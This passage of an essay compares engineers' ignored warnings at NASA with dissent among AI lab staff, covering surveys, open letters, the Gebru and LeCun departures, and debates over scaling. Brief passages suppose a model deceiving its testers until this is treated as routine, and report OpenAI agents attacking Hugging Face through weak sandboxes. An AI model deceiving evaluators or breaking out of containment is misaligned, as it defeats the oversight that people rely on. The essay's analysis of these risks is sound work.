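Even so, the engineers' objections did not get a fair hearing. To reject them honestly, managers would have had to demand the same standard of proof from both sides. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show it was ready to fly, but that evening had to prove the boosters would fail. Marshall's managers were less strict about reassuring evidence. Mulloy relied partly on tests at 30°F that, he conceded to the Commission, had used a scaled test device and not an actual joint.

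The warning then stopped a second time, with Mulloy, who considered the matter settled at his level and did not mention it when he telephoned the shuttle programme's manager later that night. Four senior officials, including the launch director, told the Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The Online Ethics Center adds that two recipients of Boisjoly's July memo were on the teleconference and kept quiet. Some people therefore failed to speak up, but the failure to hear those who did caused more damage.

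### Three explanations and their remedies

Researchers still disagree about why Thiokol and NASA went ahead. In 1991 Gregory Moorhead, Richard Ference and Chris Neck interpreted the teleconference as groupthink, made worse by a lack of time and the way the leaders ran the discussion. Some of the testimony fits this interpretation, since several people disagreed but nobody spoke when a Marshall manager asked at the end whether anyone did. But Janis's theory of groupthink is about groups that want to agree, and this group began by recommending against the launch and argued for more than two hours.

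The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, to accommodate a major customer. Boisjoly's testimony supports this, and he had warned six months earlier that NASA might give the contract to a competitor. Jerald Mason, the manager who told Lund to change hats, said Marshall's remarks made little difference to him. He had reason to say so, but one evening's pressure also cannot explain why NASA had been flying with damaged seals since 1981.

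In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the years before the Challenger accident and described a process she called the normalization of deviance. Engineers find something the design does not allow, such as a scorched seal, study it, conclude that the risk is acceptable, and record their reasons. The next flight returns safely, which seems to prove them right, so they stop treating the same damage as a warning and only something worse attracts attention. This can happen even when everybody follows the rules, speaks openly and believes that the shuttle is safe. By January 1986 the engineers were objecting to something they had helped to make normal, and they had only a judgement about cold weather to offer managers who expected numbers.

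The House Committee on Science and Technology held its own inquiry and blamed years of poor technical decisions more than poor communication.

The explanations lead to different remedies, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

| Explanation | Remedy | How the remedy could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Groupthink | Leaders speak last, ask each person for an opinion and bring in outside critics | People speak freely but agree, because they all regard the damage as routine |
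| Managerial pressure | Engineers get the power to stop a launch, and their careers and contracts do not depend on the schedule | Independent engineers approve the launch because the same damage did no harm last time |
| Normalization of deviance | Engineers write down in advance what damage will stop flights, and outsiders review every exception | Managers under pressure waive the limit, as Mulloy did |

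Vaughan's account of normalization seems to best explain the five years before the Challenger accident, while pressure better explains the last few hours. At an AI lab, normalization could begin when a model deceives its testers in a way that causes no harm. If the company releases that model and the next one does the same, a tester may record the result as known behaviour. Protection from retaliation would not help, because the tester would no longer think there was anything to report.

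### Columbia

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia, seventeen years after Challenger, suggests that the problem went beyond pressure from particular managers, which replacing them should have solved. On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on February 1, again killing seven people.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, to whose report Vaughan contributed, found a similar pattern in how NASA handled foam falling from the shuttle's external tank. The original design requirements did not allow foam to hit the shuttle, yet tanks had shed foam on more than 80 percent of the 79 flights for which there were pictures. Because shuttles kept returning safely despite the foam, NASA gradually came to treat the damage as something to repair between flights.

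During the mission, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. Managers asked whether the pictures were a mandatory requirement. The engineers could not show that they were, because they needed the pictures to assess the damage. As with Challenger, they had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers, drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and bordering on irresponsible, but did not send it. He told investigators that he had not wanted to go over his superiors' heads. Normalization had already made people less likely to notice the danger, and then engineers failed to voice their concerns fully and managers failed to hear them. In a test after the accident, a piece of foam fired at a wing panel made a hole about 16 inches across.

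Money and time played a large part in both the Challenger and Columbia accidents. NASA's selection officials had ranked Thiokol last of four bidders on design and chose it mainly because it was cheapest. Before Columbia's last flight, NASA was trying to meet a February 2004 deadline for the International Space Station. Technical commitment had a smaller role, though Ebeling's complaint about the rocket industry shows that a whole profession can stop seeing a practice as dangerous. Columbia's crew sat beside a fuel tank covered in foam, and NASA could not have removed that danger completely without giving up the shuttle, its only vehicle for astronauts. Objecting to the shuttle's basic layout therefore meant asking NASA to stop sending people into space in its own craft, a much larger request than delaying a single launch.

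NASA later wrote procedures to protect technical dissent.

### What a list of failures leaves out

Investigators chose these cases because they ended badly, and readers already know which memo proved right. In January 1986, NASA's managers had to judge Boisjoly's warning among many others. Mulloy testified that his level of management handled many problems without telling the officials above, and nobody has counted how many of the people who raised those problems were mistaken.

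Kodak explored digital technology for half a century before it failed, yet *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova, 2023) notes that scholars and business writers have mostly blamed its decline on inertia. Steven Sasson, who built the first digital camera there in 1975, recalled managers telling him, "that's cute — but don't tell anyone about it". His prototype took 23 seconds to record a black-and-white picture of 0.01 megapixels, so the remark was less absurd than it sounds in hindsight.

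Studying only failures can also make ignoring warnings look more harmful than it is. If 100 of 200 companies overrule their internal critics, and 20 companies in each half fail, overruling critics has made no difference to the failure rate. But someone who writes histories of only the 20 failures in the first half will find an ignored critic every time, and will leave out the 80 companies that ignored their critics and did well.

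Apple would be among those 80. Like Nokia, it insisted on using its own operating system. It launched the first iPhone without the fast 3G connection that Nokia's staff considered essential, and many of them thought it was a bad phone. Apple's managers were also afraid of Steve Jobs, whom Vuori and Huy describe as notorious for frightening middle managers. If the iPhone had failed, business schools could have cited these facts to explain the failure.

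Vuori and Huy suggest that leaders' technical knowledge explains the difference between Apple and Nokia. Jobs spent part of every day for six months helping to refine the iPhone's display, so his staff could not easily mislead him about its progress. Many leaders of frontier labs are researchers, which should protect them from Nokia's problem, where nobody at the top could check the reports they received. Technical knowledge might not protect them from NASA's problem, because the managers who accepted the burned seals included experienced engineers who had studied the damage for years.

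## What AI researchers and lab staff say in surveys, papers and open letters

AI labs rarely publish internal memos like those about the space shuttle's seals, so most evidence about dissent inside the labs comes from surveys, published research and letters that staff choose to sign.

### Belief in scaling outside the labs

Most of the AI researchers who answered a 2025 survey seemed to reject the labs' technical bet. The survey, part of a report on the future of the field from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society (AAAI, 2025), asked whether "scaling up" current AI approaches could lead to AGI. According to Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, 76 percent of respondents thought this "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

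The question covered all current approaches, not just language models, and asked only about making them bigger. Someone who thinks AGI needs one more idea and a lot of computing power would answer "unlikely" but could still be comfortable working at OpenAI.

The sample is also weak evidence about the labs. Of the 475 respondents, 67 percent gave a university as their main affiliation, and 19 percent, or about 90 people, gave a corporate research group of any kind. About a fifth were students. The report's introduction doesn't give the number of people invited, so readers can't work out a response rate from it. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55 percent chose reasoning and 31 percent chose robots and other embodied AI, so the 76 percent may be based on far fewer than 475 people.

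The answers on reasoning show a sharper disagreement with the labs. Of the respondents, 61.8 percent thought that symbolic AI, which uses explicit logical rules instead of learned patterns, would have to supply at least half of the techniques in a system that reasons as well as a person. Some of them have probably changed their minds since. In July 2026 Shantanu Jain, a researcher at OpenAI, listed "frontier math breakthroughs" among the achievements of the previous four years. AAAI's programme shows that the society's next presidential panel, in January 2026, was a discussion between four former presidents, not a new survey.

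Barfield, a journalist, contrasted researchers like these with the heads of the labs. Sam Altman had written that systems pointing to AGI were "coming into view", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that AGI might arrive as early as 2026. Many researchers took such statements for marketing. But a chief executive's statements are weak evidence of what the staff believe. Finding out whether employees believe in scaling more than academics do would require asking both groups the same question.

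Doubting that scaling will reach AGI is also not a safety concern, since a researcher who expects large networks to stall has less reason to fear them. Surveys about extreme outcomes measure fear more directly. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, about 15 percent of those they contacted. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or something equally bad at 5 percent, and between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, put it at 10 percent or more. Evan Hubinger, who unlike most of them works at Anthropic, puts it above 10 percent within a decade, which is high but not unusual.

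### Fewer methods and fewer places to work on them

In 2020 Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos analysed AI preprints and found that the variety of topics had stopped growing. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than academic papers but had more influence. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning that needed a lot of data and computing power, and worked less on other methods and AI ethics. In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported that industry's share of the largest AI models had risen from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021.

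The AAAI panel reported in 2025 that more and more AI researchers worked for companies because companies had the hardware, and that universities were not developing the leading models. Of the respondents who answered on ethics and safety, 58 percent were concerned that ethics research lacked resources. One respondent complained, "My students graduate and do exactly the opposite of what the world needs".

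The narrowing of AI research to deep learning fits Arthur's account of increasing returns, though the same narrowing would occur if deep learning were simply the best method. Either way, it weakens dissent about the approach, because people who leave a lab over its method have few places to develop another, and few outsiders have the equipment to check their criticism.

### Knowing where to take a concern

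Hardly anyone has surveyed lab staff about speaking up. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former insiders. Many of them did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One employee, who had not reported anything, was not well informed about the procedures and said "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". But people who agree to talk to whistleblowing campaigners are more likely than most to distrust their employers.

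AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, has designed a broader survey with Coventry University. It is open to anyone at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta, and covers the concerns staff could raise, what stops them, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist. It includes trivial questions that only an insider could answer, to screen out impostors. All questions are optional, including the name of the employer, and AIWI promises not to compare companies. That promise probably makes people more willing to answer, but it also means the results won't show whether staff keep quieter at labs more committed to their founding bet.

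A smaller study is consistent with the interviews. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* reports that engineers recognise the risks but that workplace culture prevents them from acting. The researchers plan to test this with a larger survey. They studied AI engineers in general, so, as with the interviews in other industries, the cause may have nothing to do with a belief in scaling.

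Some staff go to the press instead. Over several years, AIWI has documented six people who disclosed concerns about frontier AI and big technology companies under their own names. Between March 2025 and February 2026 alone, it identified another 16 cases in which insiders spoke anonymously through journalists, so counting only named critics would miss most of the cases it found.

### Pacing the Frontier

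On July 28, 2026, more than a thousand lab employees took a public position in *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI could greatly improve the future but that this was not guaranteed. They said the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They argued that society might need the option to slow development, but that competition kept every company and country from slowing down alone and nobody had the tools to coordinate a slowdown across the frontier.

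The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

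Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that the statement had 1,134 signers on the first day. The statement's site later showed 1,171, and Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, saw 1,324. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quoted a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signers on the first evening by the number of staff on LinkedIn.

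| Lab | Share of staff who signed | Staff | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

Korbak, Wang and Balesni report in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the number of signers from OpenAI later reached 394, which would be about 3.8 percent of its staff. The figure for Google DeepMind is probably too high, because Trask seems to have compared signers from all of Google, including a security chief in its cloud business, with the staff of DeepMind alone. Another 62 signers came from Meta on the first day. Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously missing.

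Senior people signed at a much higher rate. Those who signed included Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, and Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of Anthropic's base models, also signed. Joseph wrote that a rapid acceleration "might be dangerous for society".

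The lock-in account predicts that the people most invested in scaling will be the slowest to worry about its consequences. The signatures count against this prediction, because Anthropic, the lab most clearly founded on scaling, had the largest share of signers.

### How much it took to sign

One could conclude that the labs do not suppress dissent, because more than a thousand people said publicly that their industry might lose control of what it was building. Some went well beyond the agreed text. In a copy of the list and comments saved on the first day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), an operations manager at Anthropic called the industry's course "an insane and suicidal thing to do", and Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was making catastrophe more likely. Even after OpenAI had dismissed them, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni recalled that staff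 could until then raise safety concerns and disagree openly, which supports the same conclusion for that period.

But the statement was also unusually safe to sign. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic had called for a coordinated pause mechanism almost two months earlier, so its employees were endorsing company policy. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied when ABC7 published *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

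The request would also require no lab to change anything for now, so a signer could agree with the whole statement and keep training larger models. It is addressed to a government, but there is an innocent reason for that. Stephanie Chan, a researcher at Google, noted in her comment that antitrust rules make it hard for companies to coordinate by themselves. The argument that slowing down alone isn't viable for anyone is also the one a lab committed to the strategic bet would use to justify carrying on.

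Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a longstanding critic of the labs, accused the signers of understating the danger. If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, he argued, they would not begin a joint statement by saying that the bridge could improve commutes. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft but thought this was right, because a blunter text would have lost some important signers. Both can be correct, but a text that so many people can sign tells readers little about what any one of them thinks. The Decoder pointed out that the signers disagreed among themselves, with comments ranging from interest in an indefinite ban on AI development to the view that the current pace was not yet dangerous.

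Hardly any of the comments questioned the technical approach. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google came close when he wrote that developers can test whether an AI behaves well but not whether it will "keep behaving well when it matters". He concluded, however, that labs need the option of a slowdown rather than another kind of AI. *Pacing the Frontier* is therefore very good evidence that staff can voice dissent within the approach when their leaders share their concerns, but it provides almost no evidence about dissent that leaders reject.

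### Letters that leaders did not sign

The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 asked more of the companies themselves. Its text, which thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, reprinted in full, argued that labs knew a great deal about the risks of their systems and had little obligation to tell anyone. Confidentiality agreements kept staff from speaking, and laws that protect whistleblowers mostly covered illegal acts, whereas many of the risks were not yet subject to any law. The signers wanted companies to commit to four things:

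1. They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that staff had already earned.
2. They would set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. They would let staff raise such concerns in public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

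Thirteen people signed, eleven of them current or former OpenAI staff. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current lab employee to give his name, and he said he had no complaint about his employers. By contrast, well over four fifths of the first OpenAI signers in July 2026 used their names.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI told the signers of the 2024 letter that they were making a serious error, objecting that their demands would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they saw fit. He also said that lab employees had always been free to worry about AGI in public, with their leaders' support, as long as they didn't break confidences. In 2026 he signed *Pacing the Frontier*. If he described the unwritten rule correctly, labs had always welcomed general warnings like that one, but not demands for rights against the employer like those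 in the 2024 letter. The growth from 13 signers to more than 1,300 would then be evidence that people now worry more, but not that the rule has changed.

William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who signed in 2024 as former OpenAI staff, appear on the 2026 list as Anthropic employees. Both companies pursue scaling, which suggests that Saunders and Ziegler objected to OpenAI rather than to scaling.

In February 2026 Anthropic was in a dispute with the US government because it wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. That month, staff at Google and OpenAI wrote a letter in support of similar limits at their own companies. *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (Axios, 2026) gave an early count of more than 160 signers from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI, some of them anonymous. The signers made up about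 0.4 percent of OpenAI's staff and under 0.1 percent of the staff of Google's parent company. Roughly eight times as many OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day.

An October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public supported it. In *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), the Future of Life Institute reported that the signers included six current staff at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, but no leaders from any of the three companies.

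| Letter | What signers wanted | Signers from the labs | Position of the labs' leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn, June 2024 | Companies protect staff who warn about risks | 5 current and 8 former staff | None signed |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nobody builds superintelligence for now | 15 current staff at three labs | None signed at those labs |
| Military limits, February 2026 | Google and OpenAI adopt limits like Anthropic's | Just over 200 in an early count | Signers were asking their own leaders to change policy |
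| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The US government supports tools for a later slowdown | 1,324 in a later count | Many signed; Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it |

The pattern fits the idea that staff sign in large numbers when leaders approve, but other differences between the letters could also explain it. A ban on superintelligence is a far stronger demand than research into ways of slowing down, and fewer people may actually agree with it. Organisers may also have contacted fewer employees. And a week before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, which would have alarmed staff whatever their leaders thought. The best test would be a letter making a mild request that leaders openly opposed, and none of these letters did that.

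Knowing the order in which people signed would also help. If most employees signed before they knew that Amodei and Pachocki had, their signatures are independent evidence of concern. If they signed afterwards, some may have been copying earlier signatories, as in an information cascade. The published list doesn't show the order, because it puts well-known names first and gives no signing times.

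### What a signature leaves out

The share of staff who sign a letter depends on how many agree with it and how many of those are willing and able to sign:

$\text{share who sign} = c \times s$

where c is the share who agree and s is the chance that a person who agrees will sign. A count gives only the product. If half of Anthropic's staff agreed with *Pacing the Frontier*, about one in five of them signed. OpenAI's lower figure could mean that the same half agreed but only one in fifteen signed, or that OpenAI's staff were just as willing to sign and only about 17 percent agreed. The first would suggest silence and the second a real difference of opinion.

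Anonymous signatures offer a little evidence about whether staff fear their employers' reaction. Of the first 1,134 signers, 267 withheld their names, including about a third of those from Google, a quarter from Anthropic and under a fifth from OpenAI. Google had not endorsed the statement, which might explain its high figure. But Anthropic's chief executive had signed, and his staff still withheld their names more often than OpenAI's did. Some signers may have feared online abuse or attention from journalists more than they feared their bosses.

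People can also sign something they don't believe. When nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter against their board in November 2023, some reported pressure to sign. Signers can also have much stronger objections than the statement they sign expresses. Jacob Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July and resigned from Anthropic in protest in September. Anyone reading the list in July would have taken him for one of hundreds of people who agreed with their chief executive.

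Openness in July does not guarantee that staff will speak openly later. In the autumn, Korbak and two colleagues wrote that the way OpenAI had dismissed them had left former coworkers afraid to speak. All three had signed the statement, and Wang had coined the term "pacing", which it popularized. They do not claim that they were dismissed for signing it.

A list experiment estimates how many people hold an opinion they will not admit to. Half of a lab's staff would see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half would also see a fifth, such as "nobody can make large neural networks safe". If the averages were 1.9 and 2.2, about 30 percent of staff would agree with the fifth statement, though no one could tell which individuals did. If only 10 percent agreed when asked openly, about 20 percent would be hiding their doubts. The method needs many participants.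 Even with 500 people in each half, and answers that typically vary by about one statement, the 30 percent estimate could be off by 12 points either way.

Even a perfect list experiment would detect only doubts that people know they have. It would miss the engineer who has seen one odd result and thinks nothing of it, and the tester for whom a model's deceptions have become routine. It would also miss everyone who thought the approach was too dangerous to work on and never applied to a lab.

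## Staff who disputed the technical approach itself

Timnit Gebru at Google and Yann LeCun at Meta disputed their employers' technical approach, which most of the staff who signed open letters accepted. Both thought the industry was investing too much in ever larger language models, and both left, Gebru in December 2020 and LeCun at the end of 2025. Neither is mainly worried about human extinction. LeCun dismisses the risk, and Gebru has called it a distraction from harms that AI already causes. Their cases are good evidence of how a company treats dissent about its approach, but weaker evidence of how it would treat someone who thinks the approach could kill everyone.

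### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) with the linguist Emily Bender and others. In it, they asked when a language model becomes too big. Google was already using language models in its search engine. In two years the largest models had grown from 340 million parameters to 1.6 trillion, and Google had built the models at both ends of that range.

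Bender and colleagues objected to the carbon emissions from developing language models. An earlier study had estimated that an automated search for a better translation model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. They also objected to the training data. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users linked to, and 67 percent of American Reddit users were men. They wanted developers to collect only as much data as they had the resources to document.

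"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argued that researchers were wasting effort. According to the paper, a language model is trained only on text and has no access to what the words mean, so a high test score does not show that it understands anything. The paper said a model strings words together "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". People read meaning into fluent text anyway, which can do harm. In one case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned the "good morning" in his Facebook post into "attack them".

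Some of this is dissent within the approach, because a lab could document its data and continue with the same approach. But Bender and colleagues also asked whether anyone needed larger models at all, and urged researchers to try other directions. They made a version of the lock-in claim too, writing that developers should study possible harms early, before becoming "deeply committed to their ideas and therefore less likely to change course".

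In emails that soon became public, Gebru, her manager's manager Megan Kacholia, and Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, gave conflicting accounts of what happened next.

| Point in dispute | Google's account | Gebru's and her colleagues' account |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The authors shared the paper a day before the deadline, when review takes two weeks | Gebru had told the policy and publicity staff about the paper before writing it, and late requests were routine |
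| Fault | It ignored research on more efficient models and on reducing bias | Reviewers normally looked for confidential material, not gaps in the reading |
| Chance to revise | Reviewers explained why the paper fell short | Kacholia told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google names, and Gebru's manager could only read the criticisms to her from a confidential document |
| How the job ended | Gebru said she would leave unless Google met her conditions, and Google accepted her resignation | Gebru had offered to discuss a leaving date, and Google dismissed her at once |

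The dispute was about more than language models. One of Gebru's conditions was that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper. Kacholia refused, and gave a separate reason for ending the job immediately. The night before, Gebru had emailed a group of colleagues that they should stop writing documents about diversity because it made no difference. Kacholia said parts of that email were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager.

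Dean's criticism of the paper had some substance. In April 2021, he and other researchers calculated that the search behind the 284-tonne figure had emitted about 3.2 tonnes, so the figure was too high by a factor of 88. But a reviewer who finds a wrong number usually asks for a correction. The published paper cites more than 150 works and discusses ways to make models smaller and training more efficient, so the authors could presumably have added a few more citations. If Gebru's account of the meeting is right, this was suppression rather than an honest rejection after a fair hearing.

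The published paper lists "Shmargaret Shmitchell" in place of Mitchell's name. Charrington introduces her as a co-author in the podcast interview *Can Language Models Be Too Big?* Google locked her out of her accounts in January 2021 and dismissed her in February, saying she had taken confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. News reports said she had been using software to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Even if Google had good grounds to dismiss her, colleagues could conclude it was dangerous to defend a critic.

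More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised that the episode had led some staff to question their place at the company, and Google later promised clearer procedures for publishing research and handling departures. The paper came out in March 2021 and probably reached many more readers than it would have if Google had not intervened. Samy Bengio, Gebru's manager, resigned in April. Gebru founded an independent research institute.

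Commitment to large language models probably didn't cause all this. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had begun an extra review of papers on "sensitive topics", and that a manager had told researchers writing about recommendation software to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The topics included the oil industry, location data and self-driving cars, which have nothing to do with model size. Google seems to have been protecting its products and reputation in general. It also refused to release a chatbot that Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had built there and wanted the public to use. The refusal was partly over safety, and the two left in 2021 to found their own company. A company committed to language models above all else would more likely have released the chatbot.

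### LeCun at Meta

LeCun had far more freedom. As Meta's chief AI scientist, he said for years, in talks and online, that language models would not lead to human-level AI. In 2022 he published an alternative design based on a world model, a system that learns how its surroundings behave, predicts the effects of its actions and plans accordingly.

He also objected that language models could not be made controllable. A language model writes one token at a time. In a 2023 talk, LeCun supposed that each token has some probability e of taking the answer off course, with no way back. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

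$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$

If each token has a 1 percent chance of making the answer wrong, a 100-token answer is right about 37 percent of the time and a 1,000-token answer almost never. He said only a major redesign could fix this.

The argument is weakest where it assumes there is "no way back" from an error. Labs have since trained models to check and correct their work. If a model catches 99 of every 100 errors, the effective error rate falls from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, and a 1,000-token answer is right about 90 percent of the time. Models now do better when they write out very long chains of reasoning, whereas the formula predicts they would do worse.

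Meta tolerated LeCun's opinions but invested elsewhere. In June 2025 it put $14.3 billion into the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. FAIR, the research group LeCun had founded, became part of the division, and LeCun reported to Wang. In October, Meta cut about 600 jobs in the division, some at FAIR, but spared the team building its next large models. A month later LeCun announced that he was leaving to found a company, which became AMI Labs.

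He told the Financial Times in January 2026 that some people at Meta, perhaps including Wang, would have liked him to stop saying publicly that language models were a dead end. That month he also complained to the New York Times of a herd effect in Silicon Valley, where everyone had to work on the same thing and other approaches got little room. He was describing industry-wide lock-in, much as Arthur's model would predict.

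Commitment to a founding bet explains little of this, because LeCun wanted to continue the kind of research that FAIR had begun with and Meta was abandoning it. Rivalry is a better explanation, since Meta's Llama 4 models had disappointed in the spring of 2025 and the company reorganised its AI work soon afterwards to catch up with competitors whose method was visibly working.

LeCun could also leave and take his ideas with him. *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he was raising $1 billion for his new company. Few doubters have a Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, to help them attract investors. LeCun now also has a financial interest in being right. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), which covered his explanation of why he had left Meta, reported that he was still calling language models a dead end.

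By the autumn LeCun was conceding more. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆* (2026), a Chinese news item on his speech in Seoul, he said that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. He argued that most of the physical world is less predictable, pointing out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

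### A different bet hides different risks

LeCun's independence did not make him more worried about safety. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He attributed the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face to "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and called such incidents totally preventable. He accused many people in AI safety of having an agenda, and said that effective altruists at the labs, whose movement takes extinction risk seriously, suffered from "paranoia". Forlini notes that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, are deeply concerned.

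LeCun may be right about the sandboxes, but somebody who thinks language models are a dead end has little reason to ask what would happen if they became far more capable than people. Somebody committed to scaling likewise has little reason to ask whether it is the wrong method. LeCun has also argued that his own design would be safer because engineers could build limits into its goals. If world models succeed, AMI Labs will employ people who joined because they believe in them, and a safety researcher there who doubts those limits could face the same difficulty as a critic of scaling at Anthropic.

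Hiring people who reject a lab's method is an unreliable way to find the method's dangers. Gebru noticed harms to people whom the training data misrepresents, and LeCun noticed errors that might accumulate, but neither was looking for a model that deceives its developers.

### How far the labs have moved from scaling

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was one of the strongest early believers in scaling, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and the field was returning to an age of research. He doubted that making everything a hundred times larger would transform AI. He said scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room", so everyone did the same thing and there were more companies than ideas. Companies liked scaling partly because it was low risk, he said, since they knew roughly what they would get from more computing power,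 while a research project might produce nothing. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but something important would still be missing.

Sutskever had left OpenAI in 2024 and was running a competitor with much less computing power, which gave him a reason to think that ideas matter more than computing power. But Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, also saw growing evidence that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, might be reaching its limits, and that companies were turning to "reasoning", in which a model uses more computing power on each answer.

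Pretraining continued to produce gains. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed the figures as rare evidence from inside a closed lab. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about seven times as fast since then, by about 0.156 a year.

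But falling loss does not show that the labs are just building bigger models. Kaplan, whose 2020 paper did much to establish scaling, wrote in December 2026 that most of the recent growth in capabilities came from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the best in the world at the time. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) lists several of Kaplan's comparisons, which use Anthropic's index of results on many tests.

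| Models | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly identical | 130, 133 and 140 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o3 | Better for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found that reasoning models had driven faster progress on three of four capability measures by April 2026.

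Lawmakers may now be more committed to scale than the labs are. According to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, California's 2025 AI safety law defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, so it could miss some very capable models. Anthropic proposed in June 2026 to cut such thresholds to a tenth. This suggests that Anthropic has not staked everything on scale, since a lab that had would be unlikely to ask regulators to pay less attention to scale.

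OpenAI's chief scientist has changed position less. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) grants that developers use a variety of methods, but says that these are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. Kaplan also still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The labs no longer hold that size is nearly everything, but they still hold that a large network should first learn by prediction, and hardly any lab leader disputes that.

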